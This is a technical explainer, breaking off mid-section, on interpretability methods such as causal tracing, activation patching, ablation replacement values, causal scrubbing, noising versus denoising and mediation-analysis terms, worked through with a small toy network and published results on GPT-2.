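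Descriptions that mention only one of the two interventions can make causal tracing look like a different experiment. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al.) classifies it as a kind of ablation that adds random noise to activations. This correctly describes the noise added to the embeddings, which are activations too. But a reader who applied the description to the component under study would expect something like the third row, where inserting a noised value into M destroys the output. The paper also lists Meng et al. among the users of mediation analysis, which fits the restoration step.

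In a table comparing seven earlier works, Miller and colleagues list the replacement value in Meng and colleagues' experiment as a clean activation from another run. This correctly describes what goes into the component, but the table has no column for how the researchers corrupted the base run, so it omits the noise. Elsewhere, they cite the same study as an example of Gaussian noise and, separately, of resample ablation.

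### Noise, restoration or the map

The original procedure combined three features that researchers can also use separately: corruption with noise, restoration of clean activations, and a sweep over layers and positions to produce a map. Later authors differ in which of these features they call causal tracing.

Zhang and Nanda associate the name "causal tracing" with adding noise when they describe earlier work, but their abstract gives it as another name for activation patching in general. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues describe causal tracing as copying a representation from the normal run into a run with noise added to the subject, to estimate how much information about the fact the representation contains.

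Another use of the term requires only restoration. Heimersheim and Nanda's table of techniques lists "causal tracing" next to "denoising", for any experiment that writes clean activations into a corrupted run, and labels the opposite direction "resample ablation". The second row of the toy table is therefore also causal tracing in this sense, although it involves no noise. Heimersheim and Nanda's table repeats the name in its entry for Gaussian noise. Neel Nanda co-wrote both this guide and the paper with Zhang, so the term's meaning varies even within one researcher's publications.

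*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "activation patching" for restoring a single component and describes causal tracing as applying it systematically across all layers and token positions. But many experiments under other names include a similar sweep, so the sweep alone does not distinguish causal tracing from other activation patching.

### Recent uses of the name

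Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use "causal tracing" in several ways. The usage closest to the original is in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), which studies how language models weigh conflicting sources. To test whether the words a source uses to present its methods and statistics affect a model's estimate, Pradhan and Goley added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of those words and then restored clean activations. They call this "ROME-style causal tracing", which makes clear which version they mean.

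*Ablate and Rescue* (2026) also uses the term "causal tracing", but it makes the second prompt by replacing a noun, verb or adjective. The study dropped the original metric because its model rarely ranked the correct fact among its top predictions, and only 65 of 21,919 prompts passed a check of the model's knowledge of the answer. It instead used KL divergence to measure how far a patch moved the whole probability distribution.

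*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), a study of how transformers learn to reason in steps, uses the name "causal tracing" for an experiment that keeps only one of the three original features, the sweep over layers and positions. It involves neither noise nor restoration. The researchers replaced a token in the query and wrote the resulting activations into the clean run, as in the last row of the toy table, then measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell. A high score therefore means that the patch did a lot of damage, whereas in Meng and colleagues' study it means that the patch repaired a lot.

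Other papers use "causal tracing" as a synonym for activation patching. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which examines how language models count characters, lists causal tracing, causal mediation analysis and interchange intervention as other names for activation patching. Its experiments put clean activations into runs on corrupted prompts. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) gives a similar list and corrupts its prompts by changing one input at a time. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* cites Meng and colleagues for activation patching without using the older name "causal tracing", and defines the method with two inputs that differ in a targeted way.

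These papers are too few to show which sense is now most common, but they fit Heimersheim and Nanda's 2024 remark that researchers had not used the noise version much recently. A citation of Meng and colleagues is therefore weak evidence that a paper added noise.

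## What is put in place of the activation in zero, mean, noise and resample ablation?

In the last two rows of the toy table above, the researcher writes a damaged value of M into a run on the clean prompt. This is usually called ablation, because the aim is to remove information that the activation carried. The researcher still has to put some value in its place, and what information is removed depends on that value.

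### Four replacement values

McGrath and colleagues list four options in an appendix. Let a(x) be the activation on input x, and a′ the value that replaces it.

- Zero ablation: a′ = 0.
- Mean ablation: a′ = E[a(x′)], the average of the activation over inputs x′ from a reference set.
- Noise ablation: a′ = a(x + ε), where ε is Gaussian noise on the input.
- Resample ablation: a′ = a(x′), where x′ is a single input drawn at random from the reference set.

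Zero ablation removes everything, including whatever the activation had in common across all prompts, while mean ablation keeps that common part. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a head that outputs a name. Averaging its activation over sentences with many different names removes the particular name but keeps the information that the head is outputting a name. With noise, the researcher has little control over which information the replacement hides.

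Resample ablation also removes what was specific to x, but replaces it with details of another real input. Whatever the two inputs share stays in place, as in the swap between the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. So for both mean and resample ablation, the reference set determines what is kept. Miller and colleagues count this as an advantage because it lets researchers isolate one language task and leave general grammar processing intact.

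In the toy network Y = B × M², the clean prompt gives B = 2, M = 3 and Y = 18. The reference set here contains the clean and corrupted prompts, each with probability one half.

| Replacement | Value written into M | Output on the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of the two prompts | 2 | 8 |
| Value from the corrupted prompt | 1 | 2 |
| Random draw from the two prompts | 3 or 1 | 18 or 2, average 10 |

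Ablating the same component on the same prompt therefore lowers the output by 18, 10, 16 or, on average, 8 points, depending on the replacement. Noise ablation has no row because its result depends on the noise drawn. The draw in the previous section happened to make M zero.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, instead describe noise ablation as adding noise to the component's own value, a′ = a(x) + ε. In the toy network, the output becomes 2 × (3 + ε)², which averages 18 + 2σ² for noise with standard deviation σ. The noise therefore raises the output on average, although any single draw could lower it.

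### Averaging activations or averaging effects

The second and fourth rows of the table use the same two prompts with the same weights, but one gives 8 and the other 10. Mean ablation averages the activations first and then runs the network once:

2 × ((3 + 1) / 2)² = 8.

Resample ablation runs the network once for each replacement and then averages the outputs:

(2 × 3² + 2 × 1²) / 2 = 10.

McGrath and colleagues stress this difference. In the toy network the gap is B times the variance of M, or 2 × 1 = 2. The gap would be zero if the output depended linearly on M, but transformers contain many nonlinear steps between an activation and the output.

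Resample ablation also needs more runs, because a single draw may be far from the average. In the toy network, a draw gives 18 or 2, never the average of 10. McGrath and colleagues took replacements for each prompt from 15 other prompts. On average, these brought the ablated layer's own contribution to the answer's logit close to zero, but the results varied a lot between individual replacements.

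### Values the network never produces

The usual objection to zero ablation is that zero has no special meaning inside a network. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may rely on an activation's average value as a constant offset, and found that zero ablation gave noisy results. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing a component irrelevant to the task changes the residual stream, and later components that do matter may then receive inputs unlike any they normally get.

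McGrath and colleagues add that zeros are less of a problem in networks whose training included randomly switching off whole layers. They consider resample ablation the most principled of the four methods because every replacement is an activation that the network computed. It is therefore more likely to preserve properties of real activations, such as their few extremely large entries.

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, extends the objection to means and noise. An average of many activations may not resemble any of them, just as M = 2 occurs on neither toy prompt. Noise can also take the network outside its usual range, or do almost nothing if it is much smaller than the activation.

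These distortions can make a component look either more useful or more harmful than it is. Suppose a network estimates house prices, and its later layers raise the estimate whenever an irrelevant component is exactly at its mean. Mean ablation would then increase the error on houses that the network already overprices, making the component look useful, and reduce the error on houses that it underprices, making the component look harmful.

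One argument for zero ablation is that it tests for more information than a swap does. Swapping activations between the Colosseum and Louvre prompts tests only the information that differs between them, whereas Heimersheim and Nanda note that zeroing an activation affects the model if any of the information in it matters.

The toy network shows the same thing if M is 3 on both prompts. The mean, the corrupted prompt's value and a random draw are then all 3, so the output stays at 18. Zero ablation still gives 0, so it is the only one of these replacements that shows the output depends on M. This is useful to someone who wants to delete the component. But the drop to 0 doesn't show whether the network lost information it needed or merely received a value it could not handle.

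Redwood Research distinguishes between a component not mattering because its activation carries no information relevant to the task and not mattering because nothing downstream uses the activation at all. It wants to test the first claim, which allows the network to depend on the activation having its usual range of values. Replacing the activation with one from a random input keeps that range but breaks the link with the current input. A researcher could test the second claim by replacing the activation with enormous numbers, which would wreck the behaviour of almost any real model.

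### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance, which are deletion, where information about the input is lost, and spoofing, where misleading information is inserted. Spoofing can make the network process the input as if it were a different one, or produce a combination of activations that did not occur in training. Ideally, a measure of a component's importance would capture only deletion.

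Their proposal, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a′ that minimises E[L(Y(x | do(a = a′)), Y(x))].

L measures how far the altered output is from the network's normal output, and E averages over the inputs of the task. Since no formula gives a* directly, Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

For the toy network, let L be the squared difference between the outputs. Writing m into M gives 2m² on the clean prompt, where the normal output is 18, and m² on the corrupted prompt, where it is 1. The average error is

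½ × [(2m² − 18)² + (m² − 1)²],

which is smallest when m² = 7.4, or m ≈ 2.72. The clean prompt then gives 14.8. The average squared error is 25.6, compared with 54.5 for mean ablation, 80 for random draws and 162.5 for zeros.

Li and Janson prove that no method whose replacement value is independent of the current input can have a lower expected error than using the best constant. Any such method replaces the activation with either a constant or a random choice among constants. The expected error of a random choice is an average of the errors of those constants, so it can't be lower than the error of the best constant. Li and Janson call these methods total ablation, and they include zero, mean and resample ablation. The result doesn't cover noise ablation, because a noised value still depends on the original input.

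"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" concludes that any extra damage from another total ablation method must come from spoofing, since optimal ablation also removes all information about the input. In the paper's measurements, spoofing caused most of the damage. For the median component on the John and Mary sentences, the error under optimal ablation was about a ninth of the error under zero ablation.

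But the proof does not require a* to be a value that the network ever computes, and 2.72 occurs on neither toy prompt. The lowest error is also the right measure only for Li and Janson's question of how well the model could do without the information in a component. Redwood Research tests claims that certain information is irrelevant to the task. Spoofing is useful for that test because, if such a claim is true, misleading information of that kind should not worsen the model's performance.

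### Random replacements in causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing is Redwood Research's procedure for testing a hypothesis about how a network performs a task. The hypothesis has three parts: a diagram of the network's computation, a simpler diagram of what the network supposedly computes, and a map from each node of the simpler diagram to a node of the network.

The post illustrates this with a small network that takes three numbers and has internal nodes A, B, C and D. Under the hypothesis, A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B whether the second is, and D whether at least one of them is. The third number and node C are assumed to be irrelevant.

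If this is right, a researcher can take C's activation from any other input without harming the behaviour. She can also take A's activation from another input, as long as the first number is greater than 3 in both inputs or in neither. For instance, on (1, 6, 7), A represents "no" and the answer is "yes" because of the 6. On (2, 0, 5), A also represents "no", but the answer is "no". Replacing A's activation on (1, 6, 7) with its activation on (2, 0, 5) should therefore leave the answer at "yes".

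Causal scrubbing makes as many such replacements as the hypothesis allows. It works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset and begin at the output node.
2. List the nodes that feed directly into the current node.
3. For each of these that the hypothesis treats as important to the current node, draw a new input that agrees with the reference input on what the feeding node supposedly represents. Compute the feeding node's activation by repeating the procedure from step 2, with the new input as its reference.
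4. For all the remaining feeding nodes, draw one unrestricted random input and use their activations on it.
5. Compute the current node from the activations collected in steps 3 and 4. Whenever the procedure reaches an input node, it uses the value from the current reference input.
6. Repeat the whole process for many reference inputs, average the results, and compare them with the network's normal average on a measure such as its loss, the error that training minimises.

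A good hypothesis should leave the average nearly unchanged. If performance falls, some replacement removed information that the hypothesis had wrongly treated as irrelevant.

*Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the journal version of the theoretical paper by Geiger and colleagues, describes causal scrubbing as a chain of interchange interventions and notes that it intervenes on every connection in the network. Circuit tests usually replace only the connections outside the circuit.

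The score can depend on whether the researcher draws one input for several unimportant nodes or a separate input for each. Suppose a hypothesis treats both B and M in the toy network as unimportant to the output. In step 4, the researcher draws one prompt for both, and the output is 18 or 1, with an average of 9.5. With separate draws, the output could be 18, 9, 2 or 1, with an average of 7.5. Redwood Research uses one draw for all the unimportant nodes that feed the same node, and a new draw elsewhere. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) reuses one input for all the unimportant routes through the network.

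Scrubbing checks only whether the inputs that a hypothesis groups together are interchangeable, and Redwood Research acknowledges that passing this test doesn't rule out every wrong hypothesis. Averaging can also hide failures, because a lower loss on some inputs can cancel a higher loss on others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore normally measure the size of the change on each input before averaging.

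### Two senses of "resample ablation"

Later work on circuits often uses the term "resample ablation" even when the replacement activation isn't randomly sampled. Heimersheim and Nanda use it for any patch from a corrupted prompt into a clean run, and Miller and colleagues use it interchangeably with activation patching. In both cases the replacement typically comes from a prompt designed to have a different answer. McGrath and colleagues do sample other prompts from the dataset, as Redwood Research does for unimportant nodes, but they do so to find layers whose replacement changes the output.

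| Use of the term | Source of the replacement | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Causal scrubbing, important node | Random input that agrees on what the node represents | Output stays about the same |
| Causal scrubbing, unimportant node | Any random input | Output stays about the same |
| McGrath and colleagues | Other prompts from the dataset | Output changes if the layer matters |
| Heimersheim and Nanda | A corrupted prompt | Output changes if the activation matters |

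Suppose the hypothesis is that M in the toy network records whether the prompt is clean or corrupted. Causal scrubbing then requires a second clean prompt, where M is, say, 2.9. Replacing M in the first clean run with 2.9 gives 2 × 2.9² ≈ 16.8, close to the original 18, which supports the hypothesis. Replacing it with the corrupted prompt's value gives 2, which also supports the hypothesis.

If a paper reports that resample-ablating M hardly changed the output, the reader needs to know which input the replacement activation came from. If that input matches the original in what M is claimed to represent, the result supports the claim. The same result with a corrupted prompt suggests that M doesn't matter for this task, or that another component made up for the loss.

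Li and Janson use "resample ablation" when the replacement activation comes from an independent random input, and "counterfactual ablation" when it comes from a prompt that matches the original except for the information relevant to the task. The matched prompt depends on the original, so counterfactual ablation is not a total ablation and may leave useful information in place. It also requires suitable pairs of prompts, usually with the same tokens at all but a few positions, and some behaviours have no such pairs.

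*Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the term "resample ablation" less consistently. It first defines it as using values from a different input, and a few pages later applies "resampling ablations" to swaps between inputs that agree on a variable. Redwood Research had used the term for both operations.

### "Knockout", "ablation" and "interchange ablation"

Wang and colleagues use "knockout" to mean turning off some nodes while keeping the rest of the computation. They test their circuit by knocking out every node outside it. Their knockouts are mean ablations. They rejected zero ablation, which amounts to deleting a node outright.

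For mean ablation, "Interpretability in the Wild" averages activations over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". In the original task one name always occurs twice, so an average over those sentences would still contain the information that a name is repeated, which is a clue to the answer. The paper also averages separately within each sentence template, because the same position might hold a name in one template and a verb in another.

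With this knockout, the nodes outside the circuit still supply information about grammar, so the circuit doesn't have to compute it, as it would if those nodes were set to zero. Miller and colleagues conclude from such cases that the task a circuit has to perform depends partly on the ablation used to test it.

Other authors use "knockout" more loosely. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives it as another name for ablation, which it says researchers usually perform with zeros or means. The survey treats patching as a separate technique.

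The word "ablation" on its own has no agreed default replacement value either. Heimersheim and Nanda introduce it as setting activations to zero, but later also discuss mean ablation. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) also says it typically means setting activations to zero. Miller and colleagues use it for any replacement meant to delete a causal pathway, and count activation patching as one type of ablation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) observes that papers often leave the replacement value implicit, and credits causal scrubbing with making resample ablation a common alternative to mean ablation.

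Secondary sources disagree about which ablation Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou used in Neuron Shapley, their method for scoring neurons by how much they contribute to a network's performance. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes the method as using zero ablation, whereas Li and Janson write that Ghorbani and Zou replaced activations with their means.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) adds the term "interchange ablation" for the replacement that Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention. The survey lists it with zero and mean ablation, and describes activation patching as a tool that relies on ablation.

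Cirillo and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies sounds from spectrograms, which are images of a sound's frequencies over time. They stored an activation from the first feed-forward block while the network processed the sound of a vacuum cleaner, then wrote it into a run on the sound of rain. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. They call this ablation, although the experiment tests whether the inserted activation can produce the vacuum cleaner answer. They also call the run that supplied the activation the "base run", whereas Geiger and colleagues use "base" for the run that receives the activation.

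## Does it matter whether clean activations go into a corrupted run or the reverse?

A researcher with a clean and a corrupted prompt can patch in two directions. Heimersheim and Nanda call them denoising and noising.

- Denoising: she runs the corrupted prompt, writes in an activation from the clean prompt, and looks for replacements that restore the behaviour.
- Noising: she runs the clean prompt, writes in an activation from the corrupted prompt, and looks for replacements that break the behaviour.

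Despite their names, neither noising nor denoising requires random noise. The original form of causal tracing is a kind of denoising, and resample ablation, as circuit research commonly uses the term, is noising. Zero and mean ablation also damage a clean run, but they have no reverse, because the replacement value doesn't come from a second prompt.

The term "activation patching" covers both directions, but the two can give very different numbers. In the toy network Y = B × M², denoising M raises the output by 8 and noising M lowers it by 16, even though both experiments use the same two prompts.

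### Components that need each other and components that back each other up

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with a small circuit in which components A and B feed component C, and only C affects the output. Suppose A and B are each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. C computes either "A and B" or "A or B".

| Circuit | Clean run | Clean run with A noised | Corrupted run with A denoised | Corrupted run |
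|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C = A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the AND circuit, denoising A achieves nothing because B is still corrupted, but noising A breaks the output. A sweep that noises one component at a time therefore finds A, B and C, while a denoising sweep finds only C. In the OR circuit, denoising A is enough to restore the output, but noising A does no damage because B is still clean. The denoising sweep now finds all three components, and the noising sweep finds only C. (The guide's own entry for noising an OR circuit has "denoising C" where the argument requires noising.)

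According to Heimersheim and Nanda, AND structures can appear in transformers when a later attention head depends on an earlier one. OR structures can appear when a backup head takes over if another head fails. Backup heads usually compensate only partly. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% from McGrath and colleagues, so noising the main head would still show roughly 30% of its effect.

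In the guide's terms, denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. "Sufficient" and "necessary" apply only to the run in which the replacement took place. When patching in an activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt made the model produce "Paris" on the Colosseum prompt, Lincroft and colleagues called the activation causally sufficient "in the target context", meaning with everything else still coming from the Colosseum prompt.

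A component can also be sufficient while depending on other components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer activates on the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words are all necessary. Denoising one component at a time finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already reflects the head's output. A successful denoising patch therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit, and important components may lie upstream of it.

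### The four forward passes

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an exact formula for the gap between the two directions. They write a for the clean input, a′ for the corrupted one, and M(a) and M(a′) for the component's activation on each. The component's bypass is everything that carries information around it, which is B in the toy network. Pairing each input with each activation gives four forward passes.

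| Forward pass | B | M | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, Y(a) | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Clean with the corrupted activation, Y(a, M(a′)) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Corrupted with the clean activation, Y(a′, M(a)) | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Corrupted, Y(a′) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two effects compare different pairs of rows:

noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) = 18 − 2 = 16

denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) = 9 − 1 = 8.

The interaction term uses all four:

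INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′) = 18 − 9 − 2 + 1 = 8.

Adding INT to the denoising effect cancels Y(a′, M(a)) and Y(a′), which leaves Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)). So

noising effect = denoising effect + INT.

This is true of any network, since it is only arithmetic on four outputs. Measuring how large INT is in practice requires experiments.

INT measures how much the effect of M changes when the bypass goes from its corrupted to its clean state. Raising M from 1 to 3 adds 8 to the output when B is 1, but 16 when B is 2. A positive INT means the rest of the clean run increases the component's effect, and a negative INT means it reduces that effect. For component A, INT is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 in the AND circuit above and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 in the OR circuit.

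The same term accounts for the 8 points missing when the toy network's direct and indirect effects added up to 9 instead of 17. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the total effect is always the sum of the denoising effect, the direct effect and INT, which here is 8 + 1 + 8 = 17. Epidemiologists already knew INT as "mediated interaction", and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives it with the same four terms.

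Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect "pure" and say the noising effect includes an added interaction. Both experiments hold the bypass fixed, denoising at its corrupted value and noising at its clean value, so the word "pure" doesn't make denoising the more accurate measurement. Swapping the labels "clean" and "corrupted" would leave INT at 8, but the run that gave 16 would then supply the "pure" effect, with a minus sign. M has an effect of 8 in one setting and 16 in the other, and neither number is its true importance.

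### When the two directions agree

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* also proves that the interaction, INT, equals the change in the component times the change in the bypass times the average curvature of the downstream computation between the four runs. In a real network, the changes are vectors and the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives. In the toy network, M changes by 2 and B by 1. The relevant second derivative of B × M² is 2M, which averages 4 as M goes from 1 to 3, so INT is 2 × 1 × 4 = 8, as before.

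The two directions therefore agree exactly if either the component or the bypass has the same activation on both prompts. They also agree if the effects of the component and the bypass add, which can happen even in a nonlinear network. With Y = B + M², for example, noising and denoising both change the output by 8.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all of a model's attention heads by their effect in each direction, then computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means both directions put the heads in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

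| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| John and Mary sentences, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| John and Mary sentences, all names changed | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| John and Mary sentences, all names changed | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

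The two John and Mary entries for GPT-2 small differ only in their corrupted prompts. One swaps the names, which keeps a repeated name in the sentence, and the other uses three unrelated names. That difference alone lowers the correlation from 0.919 to 0.509.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that agreement between the two directions depends on how similar in meaning the two prompts are. The number of changed words is a poor guide to this. In the greater-than task, the model is given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. The corrupted prompt only replaces "32" with "01", yet the correlation is about as low as when all the names change. This may be because the formula depends on how far the activations move and how curved the computation is, which can't be determined from the text of a prompt.

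For the gender-bias task, Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects of attention heads added up to nearly the total effect, which means that INT was small. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* attributes this to their prompts, which differed only in "she" and "he", but its own rank correlation for the task is just 0.603. The two findings may be compatible, because Vig and colleagues examined the heads with the largest effects and all heads together, while a rank correlation also depends on the order of the many heads that have little effect.

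Interactions almost disappear in models built with Tracr, which researchers use to test their methods. Tracr compiles small programs into transformers, so the correct circuit is known in advance. It keeps each program variable in a separate part of the residual stream, so effects tend to add. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no component with an interaction above 0.00001. A method can therefore do well on these models in either direction and still give direction-dependent results on a language model trained on text.

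### One circuit, ranked both ways

Each direction misses some heads in the John and Mary circuit in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. They measured each head's effect on the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. In the table, L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, and the numbers in brackets are ranks among all 144 heads.

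| Head | Role in the published circuit | Denoising effect | Noising effect | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

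L9H6 is a name mover, a head that copies the answer to the end of the sentence. Restoring it in a corrupted run helps more than restoring any other head except L9H9. But corrupting it in a clean run slightly improves the answer, so it ranks among the three most harmful heads in the model in a noising sweep.

Induction heads such as L5H5 help detect that a name occurs twice, and S-inhibition heads use that information to steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The effects of both kinds of head depend on other heads being in their clean state, so denoising one of them alone does almost nothing. L10H7 pushes the model towards the wrong name, and it ranks last in both patching directions.

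A researcher who kept the 26 highest-ranked heads, the number in the published circuit, would get a different circuit from each sweep. Nine heads in the published circuit detect or pass on information about the repeated name. All nine rank in the top 26 under noising, but only L5H5 does under denoising. Four backup heads that behave like name movers rank between 4 and 12 under denoising, but between 15 and 128 under noising.

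The data only partly support reading a negative INT as an OR gate and a positive one as an AND gate. If the four backup heads were substitutes for the name movers, noising them should do more damage once the name movers are gone, but for three of the four, the loss of the name movers makes almost no difference. Another backup head, L10H2, has an INT of only −0.07, yet its noising effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the researchers also noise the name movers. A head's INT measures how it interacts with the rest of the model as a whole, so it can't be used to identify a particular partner.

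Groups of heads also interact. Noising the 26 heads in the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help while the circuit is intact, since noising them alone lowered the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit's heads are corrupted, these other heads push the model towards the wrong name, and noising them too raises the logit difference by about 1.08.

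Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest reporting the interaction as a result in its own right. They don't recommend switching to denoising or correcting for INT, because either would hide the heads that matter only in combination. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) made a similar case to medical researchers, who often treated the term as a nuisance. INT takes little compute for a single component, because a researcher who has patched in one direction needs only one more forward pass per prompt pair.

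### Two meanings of "natural indirect effect"

Mediation analysts also use both directions, and they have given the name "natural indirect effect" to each of them.

The term "natural indirect effect" comes from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), which also contains the drug and aspirin example. To find this effect, Pearl withholds the drug but gives each patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken with the drug. The treatment (the drug) stays at its baseline, and only the mediator (the aspirin) changes. If the clean prompt is the treatment and the corrupted prompt is the baseline, the natural indirect effect is the denoising effect, 9 − 1 = 8.

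Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist, calls that quantity the pure indirect effect. He uses "natural indirect effect" for the change in outcome when the treatment stays in place and only the mediator is set back to its baseline value. In the drug trial, this is how much of the benefit disappears when patients get the drug but their aspirin is held at the level each would have taken without it. In the toy network, it is the noising effect, 18 − 2 = 16. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* uses the terms the same way, adding mediated interaction to the pure indirect effect to get the natural indirect effect.

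VanderWeele's vocabulary goes back to a 1992 paper by James Robins and Sander Greenland. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), they defined a "pure direct effect" and a "total indirect effect", and Pearl later adopted the pure direct effect under the name "natural direct effect". The two conventions therefore agree about the natural direct effect, which is 2 − 1 = 1 in the toy network, and differ only about the natural indirect effect.

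| Quantity | Toy value | Pearl | VanderWeele |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) | 1 | Natural direct effect | Natural direct effect |
| Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) | 8 | Natural indirect effect | Pure indirect effect |
| Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) | 16 | | Natural indirect effect |

One attraction of VanderWeele's convention is that the natural direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect, here 1 + 16 = 17. Under Pearl's, they add up only when there is no interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an extreme example from a book by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie. A drug activates proteins, and the drug and the proteins then attack the disease together. Neither does anything alone, so Pearl's direct and indirect effects are both zero, although the drug works. VanderWeele's indirect effect equals the whole benefit, because giving the drug without the activated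 proteins would achieve nothing. The example is an AND gate, for which Pearl's convention gives the same answer as denoising and VanderWeele's gives the same answer as noising.

Machine learning papers use both meanings of "natural indirect effect". *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) defines it in VanderWeele's way. So do Vaidyanathan and colleagues, on the grounds that noising is more common in practice. Their main definition cites Pearl's 2001 paper, although they explain in a footnote, and only there, that Pearl defined the term differently. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the ambiguity by calling the two quantities the pure and the total natural indirect effect.

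Vig and colleagues computed Pearl's version. Their baseline is the "nurse" prompt, and their treatment changes "nurse" to "man". To measure the indirect effect, they keep the baseline prompt and change only the mediator. In VanderWeele's terms, this is a pure indirect effect, which they divide by the baseline score.

Readers can recover the other version from the same paper by subtracting the direct effect from the total effect, which gives VanderWeele's natural indirect effect on the same scale. In the toy network, where the corrupted score is 1, this is 17 − 1 = 16. The two versions are equal when INT is zero, a condition Vig and colleagues state as an equation.

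Their experiment could be called noising or denoising, depending on which prompt is considered clean, though the forward pass is the same either way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues equate the treatment with the clean prompt, which would make "man" clean and the experiment denoising. But the stereotype under study appears on the "nurse" prompt. A researcher who calls that prompt clean because it produces the behaviour would say the experiment puts a corrupted activation into a clean run, which is noising.

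### Names for the two runs

"Clean" and "corrupted" describe what the prompts contain, as do "treatment" and "baseline". "Source" and "base" describe which run supplies the activations and which receives them. The two kinds of name aren't interchangeable, because a clean run is the source in a denoising experiment and the base in a noising one.

| Work | Run that supplies the activation | Run that receives it |
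|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues | Source | Base |
| Heimersheim and Nanda | Source | Destination |
| Lincroft and colleagues | Source | Target |
| Cirillo and colleagues, vacuum cleaner example | Base | Target |
| Vig and colleagues, indirect effect | Set-gender | Null |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues, denoising | Clean, or treatment | Corrupted, or baseline |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues, noising | Corrupted, or baseline | Clean, or treatment |

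"Null" is the name Vig and colleagues give to leaving the prompt as it is, and "set-gender" is the change from "nurse" to "man".

"Base" is the word in the table most likely to mislead, because two of the works use it for opposite runs. Cirillo and colleagues use it both ways in their survey. Their formula for attribution patching, a faster gradient-based approximation, estimates the effect of changing the base activation to the target activation, so the base there is the run that receives the replacement.

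## Do path patching, edge patching and subspace patching replace the same thing?

Corrupting the S-inhibition head L8H6 in a clean run lowered the logit difference more than corrupting any other head. Every later head and MLP block received the corrupted output through the residual stream, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the drop. Path patching and edge patching replace an activation for only some of the components that normally receive it. Subspace patching replaces only part of the activation vector, usually for all of those components.

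### Every receiver, one receiver or one chain

In a new toy network, component A feeds both the output and a component B, where B = 2A and the output is A + B. On the clean prompt, A is 1, so B is 2 and the output is 3. On the corrupted prompt, A is 0.

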